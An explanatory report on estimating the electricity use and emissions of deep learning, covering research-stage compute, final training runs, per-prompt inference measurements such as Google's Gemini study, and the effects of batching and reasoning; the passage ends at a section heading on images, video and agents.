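# Energy and carbon consequences of scaling deep learning to real-world applications

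## How a deep learning application uses energy

Deep learning is a form of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples. An input such as a photograph passes through many layers of simple arithmetic, and numbers stored in those layers, called parameters, determine the output. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly. Inference is running the finished network on a new input. Both training and inference consist of arithmetic on chips, so a model uses electricity while its developers build it and again every time somebody uses it.

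Public concern at first centred on training models. MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint*, an article from August 2020, cites an estimate by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that training one large model produces 626,000 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. It has since become common to hold the opposite view, that building a model takes little energy and that energy use becomes large when a whole population uses it. Testing that view requires a few units, a short formula and an understanding of which machines do the computing.

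### From first experiments to daily use

Suppose a company wants a model that detects people and vehicles in camera images. Its engineers begin with small networks and try different layouts and settings, and they abandon most of these attempts. They may run other models to produce artificial training images. Some runs crash and have to start again. The engineers then launch the final training run, which produces the version they release. The research stage is all the computing before release, including the final run.

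Developers tend to report the final training run, so it is easy to mistake it for the whole development stage. Denain and Wu (2026) examined three companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending.

Most of this work happens in data centres, buildings that house computers (servers) in racks. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from 7% at efficient large sites to more than 30% at inefficient ones. Servers for deep learning contain accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs).

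An energy estimate that counts only the accelerator chips misses roughly half of the electricity used. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives 1,000 watts for each of the 72 chips in a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and 130,000 watts for the full rack, so the chips account for about 55% of the rack's power. If cooling and power delivery add a fifth to the rack's power, the chips' share of the building's electricity falls to 46%. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also puts the share at less than half.

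After release, the camera model is deployed, and it could run on a server or on the device that takes the pictures. A phone app may send each photo to a data centre, where a server runs the model and returns the answer, or the phone may run the model on its own chip and battery. In a car, an onboard computer powered by the vehicle analyses images for as long as the car drives. A security camera can run the model day and night on mains power, or stream its video to a server. Vivienne Sze, a chip designer quoted in the MIT article, lists reasons to move the computing onto the device: less personal data leaves it, no energy is used to send the data away, and the answer arrives sooner, which matters for driving.

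The choice of machine also determines where the electricity use is counted. Data centre meters do not record the electricity used by a car's computer or a phone's chip. The IEA expects vehicles, robots and other devices to shift some of AI's electricity demand out of data centres, but says it is uncertain how large that demand could be.

Developers return to the research stage after deployment when they retrain or replace a model. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, describe training as periodic and very energy-intensive, and inference as using far less energy per task but running continuously, "often across millions of devices".

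### Power, energy and operations

A watt (W) measures power, the rate at which a machine uses energy; one watt is one joule per second. A human body runs at roughly 100 watts. A watt-hour (Wh) measures the energy used over time. A 1,000-watt chip that runs for one hour uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour. Reports on data centres often mix the two, because builders describe a site by its power capacity and statisticians describe it by its yearly energy. A one-gigawatt site running at full capacity all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, but most sites draw less than their capacity.

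The comparisons below use Ostrovsky's figure of 29,000 watt-hours a day for an average American household. The last row instead uses the IEA's statement that 950 terawatt-hours is slightly more than Japan uses in a year.

| Unit | Watt-hours | About as much electricity as |
|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | 1 | a 10-watt light bulb uses in six minutes |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1 thousand | an American household uses in 50 minutes |
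| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1 million | the same household uses in five weeks |
| Gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1 billion | 94 such households use in a year |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion | Japan uses in nine to ten hours |

A single use of a model usually takes about as much energy as the top row of the table shows, or less. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message on a free chatbot. Training the largest models takes an amount near the bottom of the table. The world's data centres together use hundreds of terawatt-hours a year.

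When nobody has measured a model's energy use, estimates often start from the number of floating-point operations it performs. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) distinguishes FLOPs, the number of operations, from FLOPS, the number of operations per second. It also collects operation counts for image classifiers. AlexNet, a network from 2012, needs 1.42 billion operations per image and names the right object 56% of the time on a standard test. One of the most accurate networks of 2021 reached 90% but needed 1,040 billion operations, over 700 times as many. A 2019 network reached 79% with slightly fewer operations than AlexNet. Two models that do the same job can therefore differ greatly in energy per image,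 and their release years are a poor guide to which uses less.

The step from operations to energy is a division. A chip's efficiency is its speed divided by its power, in operations per second per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel and leave operations per joule:

energy in joules = operations ÷ operations per joule

On a chip that performs a trillion operations per joule, the 1,040-billion-operation network would use about one joule per image, or 0.0003 Wh.

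Desislavov and colleagues used the manufacturers' peak speeds in this calculation, which was good enough for the long-term trends they wanted. For a single model, peak speeds give too low an estimate, because chips running real programs spend time waiting for data and still draw power while they wait. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a program achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training a language model, and less for later training by trial and error, in which the model has to generate many answers. Utilisation tends to be lower in experiments than in final runs, since machines sit idle between jobs or while engineers look for a fault.

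The building that houses the computers also uses electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. The IEA gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or in-house ones. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total electricity use by a quarter for the same computing. PUE applies only to data centres, so an estimate for a phone or a car has to account for that machine's own losses, such as those from charging the battery.

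Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, put these pieces together in the standard form:

energy = power × running time × PUE

A training run of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of what Ostrovsky gives for the largest recent language models, can serve as an example. The chips have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the value Denain and Wu use for one common Nvidia GPU. At 25% utilisation, the run needs 1.12 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the server draw an assumed 1,000 watts, the equipment uses 1.12 GWh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises the total to 1.35 GWh. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, and at the same power the total would be 2.25 GWh with 15% utilisation but 0.96 GWh with 35%, a difference of more than a factor of two.

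The emissions from electricity use equal the amount used multiplied by its carbon intensity, which is the greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour. Carbon intensity is measured in grams of CO2 equivalent, which counts other gases by their warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. It varies by place and hour with the mix of coal, gas and renewable power. At 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, the run above would cause 135 tonnes of emissions, and at 500 grams it would cause 675 tonnes. Neither figure includes embodied emissions, which come from making and disposing of the chips, servers, devices and buildings.

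### The claim and its formula

The claim under test is that research uses little energy, and that the large energy use comes when a model serves a whole population. Desislavov and colleagues state the reasoning most clearly. A single inference takes far less energy than training, but developers train a model once and people then apply it millions of times, so inference accounts for most of the computing "solely because of the multiplicative factors". *The environmental consequence of deep learning*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes potentially millions of copies of a model at work, with an impact orders of magnitude larger than that of training it. The IEA wrote in 2026 that the balance of AI's energy use had already shifted "decisively from training to inference". Koomey and Masanet say only that inference may become the dominant source of demand.

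The evidence for this is thinner than the number of repetitions suggests. Desislavov and colleagues cite an estimate that inference makes up as much as 90% of costs, but their source is an online talk from Amazon's cloud business about making inference cheaper. They calculated the energy of one inference with some care, but they did not count how many inferences people make, which they wrote was very difficult to estimate and left for future work. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless cites them as having shown that inference accounts for most of the computing effort of widely used models. The conclusion may well be right for such models, but it depends on the number of inferences, which they did not measure.

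It is also plainly wrong for some models. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* that experiments and training dominate the energy use of academic researchers, whose models never reach many users.

Whether the claim holds for a given application therefore depends on how large the research stage is, how much energy one use takes and how many uses there are. The formula is short:

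total energy = research energy + (energy per use × number of uses)

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) gives a version that adds up inference energy period by period, which helps when energy per use changes during deployment. But its first term is training energy, and counting only the final training run there understates the energy used in research and makes the claim look stronger than it is.

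If research took 1 GWh and each use takes 1 Wh, deployment overtakes research in energy use after a billion uses. A service with a billion uses a day reaches that point on the first day, while a laboratory demonstration with a few thousand visitors never does. Even when deployment uses ten times as much energy as research, the research may have used as much as a small town, so its energy use is small only by comparison.

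Fernandez and colleagues calculate the energy per use of a model, including the energy spent before it was deployed. They divide the energy of experiments and training by the number of uses over the model's lifetime, then add the energy of the use itself and a share of the energy used to make the hardware. As the number of uses grows, the share from experiments and training shrinks towards zero.

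An energy estimate must first define "one use". For a chatbot, it can be one prompt. For the camera model in a car, one image is an awkward unit because eight cameras that each deliver 30 images a second would produce 864,000 images in an hour. An hour of driving is easier to combine with traffic data. The estimate can use either unit, as long as the energy per use and the number of uses are based on the same one.

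### Why published answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count. Some count only the GPU's power, as reported by software, while others include processors and memory or measure at the building's main meter. Kim and colleagues note that results for training can also change significantly depending on whether they include failed runs and the search for good settings. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh per message already includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so using it in the formula as energy per use and then adding research energy would count part of the research twice.

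Companies also publish little about energy use. OpenAI and Google have each given a figure for the energy a prompt uses, but Fernandez and colleagues consider the two difficult to compare because neither company made clear enough what kinds of request its figure covers. The IEA adds that no company with such a figure has said how it will divide its planned computing capacity between training, text, video and other work. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot check a figure for one prompt against a company's total energy use.

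Energy figures for AI tasks go out of date quickly. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Over the same period, people have started using video generation and agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. These can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text reply. A two-year-old figure for a text prompt could therefore be a hundred times too high for the same prompt today, but far too low for a request that involves video or an agent.

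## Counting the energy of research and training

Outsiders can estimate the energy of the final training run more easily than that of any other part of the research stage. The run has a start and an end, it uses one set of chips, and researchers often know roughly how many operations it took. The experiments before it leave fewer records. Energy estimates for the whole research stage therefore usually start with the final run and add an estimate for the rest.

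### Estimating the final run

The calculation first turns operations into running time, then running time into energy:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

energy = chip-hours × power per chip × PUE

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the power per chip includes its share of the server's power. The same two-line calculation applies to face-recognition and protein models, which require far fewer operations.

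This example is a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size Ostrovsky gives for recent frontier training, on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The assumed values are 35% utilisation, 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server (1.275 kW per chip) and a PUE of 1.2.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual speed of one chip | 989 trillion × 0.35 | 346 trillion operations per second |
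| Running time | 10²⁶ ÷ 346 trillion ÷ 3,600 | 80 million chip-hours |
| Energy of the servers | 80 million × 1.275 kW | 102 GWh |
| Energy of the data centre | 102 GWh × 1.2 | 123 GWh |

With 100,000 chips the run would last about 33 days. It would use as much electricity as 11,600 American households do in a year.

Measurements from a real run give a similar answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded the power draw of H100s during the training of Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and learned from 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining, the main phase of training, which took 1.05 million chip-hours and 1,423 MWh. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations and implies that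 the chips ran at about 31% utilisation. Average power was 1.35 kW per chip, including the building's overhead, against 1.53 kW in the example. Olmo's chips did less per hour than the example assumes but also drew less power, and the two differences cancel almost exactly: at Olmo's rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 123.5 GWh. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured only the GPUs, then multiplied by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and by a PUE of 1.2.

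Someone who knows the chip-hours can skip the first line of the formula. The research group Epoch AI did this for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, by 2.03 to account for the other hardware, and by a PUE of 1.2, then took three quarters of the result because chips rarely draw their maximum. This gave 310 GWh, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI inferred the number of chip-hours from xAI's public statements, which it calls vague, so any error in that number probably matters more than the choice between 1.3 and 1.5 kW.

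The peak speed also depends on the format of the numbers. The figure of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion for MiniMax-M2, a Chinese language model, because its developer trained it with 8-bit numbers, which chips multiply faster. Confusing the two speeds changes the answer by a factor of 1.5.

A single utilisation figure works less well for models that go through a long stage of reinforcement learning. This is training by trial and error, in which a program scores the model's answers and the training reinforces whatever led to the good ones. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which shows how little people outside the companies know about it. If a fifth of the operations in the example ran at 10%, the total would rise from 80 to 120 million chip-hours and from 123 to 184 GWh. The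 energy figure of 184 GWh is somewhat too high, because waiting chips draw less power. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that wrote answers drew about 600 watts, while those that updated the model spent three quarters of their time waiting and averaged 130 to 220 watts.

### Where the number of operations comes from

Companies rarely publish how many operations a training run took. Epoch AI keeps a database of 1,102 notable models, and Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of them have no figure, including many of the newest leading models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI fills gaps either by working from the chips and their running time or by counting the arithmetic that the training required. Anyone reusing such a figure needs to know which method produced it, because if Epoch AI calculated the operations from chip-hours,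 using those chip-hours directly is better than converting the operations back with a different guess at utilisation.

Outside estimates can also be far off. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, some of the models used considerably less, and the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶, since Kaplan said only "most".

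Under the example's assumptions, the final training run of most 2026 Claude models used less than 123 GWh. This ceiling is rough because Anthropic did not publish the utilisation or the energy used. Newer chips would lower it, and a long stage of reinforcement learning would raise it.

The highest public estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the same assumptions, this would take 1,150 GWh, although a 2026 model probably ran at least partly on chips that do more work per watt-hour than an H100. The fact that estimates for Claude were too high is not enough reason to lower the OpenAI figure, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

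### Adding the experiments

A final run at this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that starts it with the wrong settings loses much of that money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says this is why developers experiment first, to be sure that the method is right before they commit to the large run.

No large company has published how much energy its whole research stage uses, but some spending figures are available. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research,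 for a total of $5 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. For most models, it converted the number of operations to chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of operations, so it based its estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It estimated the total for all the final runs at about $500 million.

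Denain and Wu later repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later, because developers pay for the computing some months before a release.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share of final runs |
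|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Total research spending was thus four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of spending falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

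Spending is an imperfect stand-in for energy, mainly because a company pays the same rent for a busy chip as for an idle one. Experiments use chips less fully than the final run does, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. It also buys somewhat less electricity, but the difference is smaller because an idle chip still draws power. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, so chip-hours were a good guide to energy in that case. Prices add further error. Denain and Wu allow a twofold range in the price of a chip-hour, and a company may rent older, cheaper chips for its experiments than for its final run.

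The accounts also have gaps. Z.ai reported only the research computing it bought from other firms, not the hardware it owns, so its final runs probably used less than 12.3% of the true total. The $5 billion figure for OpenAI depends on Epoch AI's guess about the accounts and on OpenAI's projections for the last quarter of 2024.

These shares describe a whole company over a year, not a particular model, and some of the experiments serve later models or no model at all. Dividing 123 GWh by the highest and lowest shares therefore gives only a rough estimate of 540 to 1,280 GWh for the research stage. Anyone who needs a single number for a large language model can multiply the energy of the final run by six or seven, provided they also give the range.

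### What one laboratory measured

The Allen Institute has published the most detailed figures for development energy. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the institute's earlier OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers logged GPU power several times a second on one server in each run and multiplied by the number of servers. The 813 development runs used 459 MWh, a third of the total, and the final runs used 913 MWh.

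Both figures are too low because they leave out everything in the server except the GPUs. Applying the factor of 1.74 from the later Olmo 3 work would raise the total from 1.4 to 2.4 GWh. The figure for the largest model also seems to be wrong. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on that model, lists 257 MWh for its GPUs and a PUE of 1.12, which multiply to 288 MWh. The figure in the 2025 study is 230 MWh, which is 257 divided by 1.12. The emissions in the study match 288 MWh, so that part of the calculation used the correct figure.

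The balance had reversed a year later for Olmo 3, whose final runs used 1.95 GWh, or 16% of a total of 12.3 GWh. Experiments and failed runs used about 8.3 GWh. Generating synthetic training data on Frontier, an American supercomputer, used another 2 GWh.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the change to the number of training stages. The earlier work consisted mostly of pretraining. After pretraining, Olmo 3 also went through further training on selected texts, training on example answers and reinforcement learning, and engineers had to find good settings for each stage. Experiments made up 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining, where the final runs are large, and more than 91% in every later stage. The share reached 97.5% in the work on selecting and mixing training texts, where engineers tried many combinations in short runs.

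Olmo 3 comes in an ordinary version and a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the training that both versions share, the larger thinking model took another 98 MWh to train and the ordinary one took 5.7 MWh. The thinking model's answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them used 87% of the 98 MWh. Pretraining used much more energy, at 1,423 MWh. The experiments used to develop the stages after pretraining took far more energy than the final runs of those stages.

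The Olmo 3 study slightly understates how much development's share of total compute grew. It gives the earlier share as about 50%, but the 2025 study had found that development equalled half of final training, not half of the total. The share was 41% by chip-hours and 33% by electricity before rising to more than 80%.

Morrison and colleagues point out that their result falls within the range that Denain and Wu found by a completely different method. This agreement is evidence that the company figures are not an accident of accounting. But Olmo 3 is one project, and its final runs were roughly a hundredth the size of those for frontier models. The share that went to experiments also depends on how much the institute chose to explore. It could be much lower for a developer who copies a published recipe and much higher for one who invents a new method.

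### The five-cars estimate and its correction

Leaving out experiments makes an estimate too low, but counting them wrongly can make it far too high. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum at the University of Massachusetts, overestimated emissions in this way. Its figure was 626,000 pounds, the lifetime emissions of five cars. Strubell later worked on both Olmo studies.

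The figure concerned a neural architecture search at Google, in which a program proposes many network layouts, trains and tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones. Google's researchers had published the amount of training but not the energy it used. Strubell and her colleagues worked out how long the search would have taken on ordinary GPUs, applied an average PUE of 1.58 and the average American carbon intensity, and arrived at 656 MWh and 284 tonnes.

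David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, could look up what the company had actually run. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), they put the search at 7.5 MWh and 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the earlier estimate. Strubell's team had assumed the full-size model throughout, but Google's program had tested its layouts on a small stand-in, which accounts for a factor of nearly 19. The remaining factor of almost five came from Google's chips and data centre, which were more efficient than the averages used in the estimate.

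Articles such as MIT's introduced another error by attributing the 284 tonnes to the training of one large model. The figure was for a search, which Google needed to run only once. Strubell's paper gave a separate figure of 192 pounds for training a large translation network of the type that the search was meant to improve. Publications still repeat the comparison with cars, including *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, which applies it to the search and notes only that later work refined such estimates.

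A checker should look for any calculation that multiplies the number of experiments by the energy of a full-size run, because this can greatly overstate the total. Development of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models involved 375 runs, which together used 196 MWh, or about half a megawatt-hour each. Training the finished OLMo 2 model of that size took 157 MWh. Multiplying 375 by 157 MWh would give 59 GWh, 300 times the measured amount. Most experiments stop early or use a small part of the data, so an estimate needs their total chip-hours, or at least the size and length of a typical run.

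## Measuring the energy of a single use

Published estimates for one short chatbot answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 33 of them in a database of 134 estimates for AI tasks. The lowest is for a small open model, and the highest is a 2023 calculation that relied on analysts' early guesses. Five estimates for the standard versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for a comparable large service, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Estimates for the same kind of service are thus similar, and the differences are far larger when researchers count different hardware or units of work.

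### Choosing what to count

A single chatbot prompt may involve several models, such as one that routes the question and one that writes the reply. The choice of unit matters much more for an agent, because one typed request can set off a dozen or more calls to the model. Energy per call may therefore be a small fraction of energy per request. Watershed, a company that has proposed rules for corporate AI emissions accounting, advises businesses to ask their AI providers for energy per token, according to Trellis. A business could multiply that figure by its own token counts to estimate the energy used for any task.

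The measurement boundary determines which hardware counts. The narrowest boundary covers only the accelerators. Wider ones add the server's processors and memory, the idle machines kept in reserve for busy hours and breakdowns, and the building's cooling and power delivery. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, 127 include the accelerators, 112 include processors and memory, 94 include cooling and power delivery, and only one fully includes idle machines.

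Researchers can measure the energy use of a production service as it handles real requests, or of a model running on a test bench. Only operators have the access needed for production measurements, and they publish few details. Anyone with the same chips can repeat a bench measurement of an open model, but the result depends on how closely the test imitates a busy service. Researchers calculated most published figures from assumptions about speed, power and utilisation instead of measuring them. Bahi classifies 98 of the 134 figures as modelled in this way.

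The last choice is between a median and a mean. A median describes a typical request, but a deployment total requires the mean, because a few long requests can use much of the energy. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large language models, but puts a billion such queries at 0.7 GWh, or 0.7 Wh each. Uneven demand, spare servers and networking explain a factor of 1.31 of the difference. The remaining factor of about 1.7 is the gap between the median and the mean.

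### Google's measurement of Gemini

Only Google's estimate, published in August 2025, fully includes idle machines. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the company's Gemini assistant as it served the public. They identified every model the app used, including those that classify, rank or route prompts, and matched each one to the machines running it. They recorded power at the machines' power supplies, separated active from idle time, and added the data centre's overhead, which is low at Google (an average PUE of 1.09). They then divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it had served over a day or longer. The estimate excludes training, data storage, the user's device and the network between the user and the data centre.

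Google calculated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. It also calculated a narrower figure to match the scope of common bench tests, counting only active accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

| Component | All data centres (Wh) | Most efficient tenth (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
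| Processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04, not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02, not counted |
| Cooling and power delivery | 0.02 | 0.01, not counted |
| Published figure | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The two published figures differ by a factor of 2.4, partly because they count different components. Counting all four components in the most efficient tenth of data centres would give 0.17 Wh, so the choice of data centres accounts for a factor of 1.4 and the choice of components for 1.7. Bahi and others use a similar ratio, 1.72, to convert accelerator energy into total energy. This ratio corrects for uncounted hardware, but not for a test that keeps its chips busier than a real service can.

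Google put the median prompt's emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. It put water use at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, which covers cooling at the data centre but not at power stations. The figures for the narrower approach are 0.01 grams and 0.15 millilitres in the study's text, but 0.02 grams and 0.12 millilitres in its table. The electricity part of the table's carbon figure corresponds to 0.17 Wh, not 0.10 Wh, so neither set of figures is safe to reuse.

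Critics object most to Google's use of a median. Google replies that a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, so a mean would misrepresent the typical user. That is a fair defence of 0.24 Wh as a description of ordinary use, but it also confirms that the figure is too low for calculating Gemini's total energy use. Google also calculated the median in an unusual way. It ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt and reported that model's average. If 60% of prompts went to a model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to models averaging 5 Wh, this method would still give 0.24 Wh, although the mean would be 2.1 Wh.

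Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, complains that Google did not disclose the length of the median prompt and its answer, which model served it, or whether its figure covers features such as web search. Oviedo and colleagues criticise disclosures based on a single representative query, which hide how energy use varies with length. Google's study also covers only text prompts, and Bahi notes that no provider has published measurements for its leading video or agent systems.

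The carbon figure depends on an accounting choice. Google used a market-based carbon intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives it credit for the clean electricity it buys. It also published a location-based intensity of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, which reflects the grids that supply its data centres. At that intensity, the median prompt would cause about 0.09 grams of emissions, nearly three times the headline figure.

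### Other estimates for a chat message

Epoch AI's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot message is 2.5 times Google's figure, but it includes a share of development energy. That share is hard to separate because the energy calculated for the reply depends on the assumed chip utilisation. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply takes about 100 trillion operations. By a rough calculation, one chip in the H100 server from the training example would do this in about a second at 10% utilisation and use 0.43 Wh with overhead, leaving 0.17 Wh for development. At 5% utilisation, the reply alone would use 0.86 Wh, more than Epoch AI's total estimate.

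Oviedo and colleagues avoid guessing utilisation by starting from how fast a server produces text:

energy per answer = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × PUE

An eight-chip H100 server typically draws about 7.1 kW when busy, or 70% of its 10.2 kW maximum. Assuming it produces a total of 2,000 tokens per second across all the users it serves at once, a 300-token answer uses 0.36 Wh at a PUE of 1.2. Oviedo and colleagues ran a version of this calculation 10,000 times with varying inputs. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

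Bench measurements can be well below the production figure. Chung, Wu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 46 open models for *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) and found that an ordinary chat reply used 184 joules on average, or 0.05 Wh. This covers only the GPUs, and applying Google's ratio would raise it to 0.09 Wh. The average is for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, with each model at its most efficient setting. A commercial service cannot always run at that setting, because it has to keep spare machines and reply quickly when demand changes.

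Other bench tests give much higher figures. Elsworth and colleagues compared two benchmarks of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which gave about 0.28 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. The higher figure came from AI Energy Score, which runs one prompt at a time to make models easier to compare. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that estimates made under such conditions overstate the energy use of a busy service by 4 to 20 times.

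### Why the same model can use more or less energy

Running one prompt at a time wastes energy because a language model produces one token after another, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one. If the server handles 100 users' requests together, which is called batching, one fetch can serve 100 tokens. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, though each user waits longer for the next word. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that going from one request to eight cut energy per token by about 84% with short texts but only 67% with longer ones, in models with a standard design that uses a lot of memory.

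Batching and other serving choices can together affect the energy of a request more than the choice of model does. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that one request to an 8-billion-parameter model used 0.12 Wh of GPU energy when requests were unbatched and the model ran with 32-bit numbers. The same model used 0.0011 Wh per request, about 100 times less, with 16-bit numbers, efficient serving software and requests that arrived at regular intervals. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that energy per token depends on the model, hardware, serving system and workload together.

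A longer answer takes more tokens, and it can also make each token more expensive. The chip stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it need not compute them again. Long answers fill this store, known as the KV cache, and leave room for fewer users in a batch. A reasoning model, such as the thinking version of Olmo 3, runs into both problems. Chung and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B, an open model that can work with or without reasoning:

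| | Chat, no reasoning | Problem solving, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch (requests) | 512 | 128 |
| GPU energy per token (joules) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| GPU energy per answer (Wh) | 0.026 | 0.61 |

The answers were 11 times as long and each token took twice the energy, so an answer used 23 times as much. The average factor across all the models tested was 25. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh for long reasoning answers, about 13 times their estimate for ordinary queries. The figure for long answers is probably too low, because they assume that servers don't slow down as answers grow beyond 4,000 tokens.

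Larger models use more energy per token, but an estimate needs both the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters at a time. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, used 3.6 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter version, which uses all of its parameters. A third Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active, used more energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter version because it needed more chips to hold its parameters.

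### Images, video and agents

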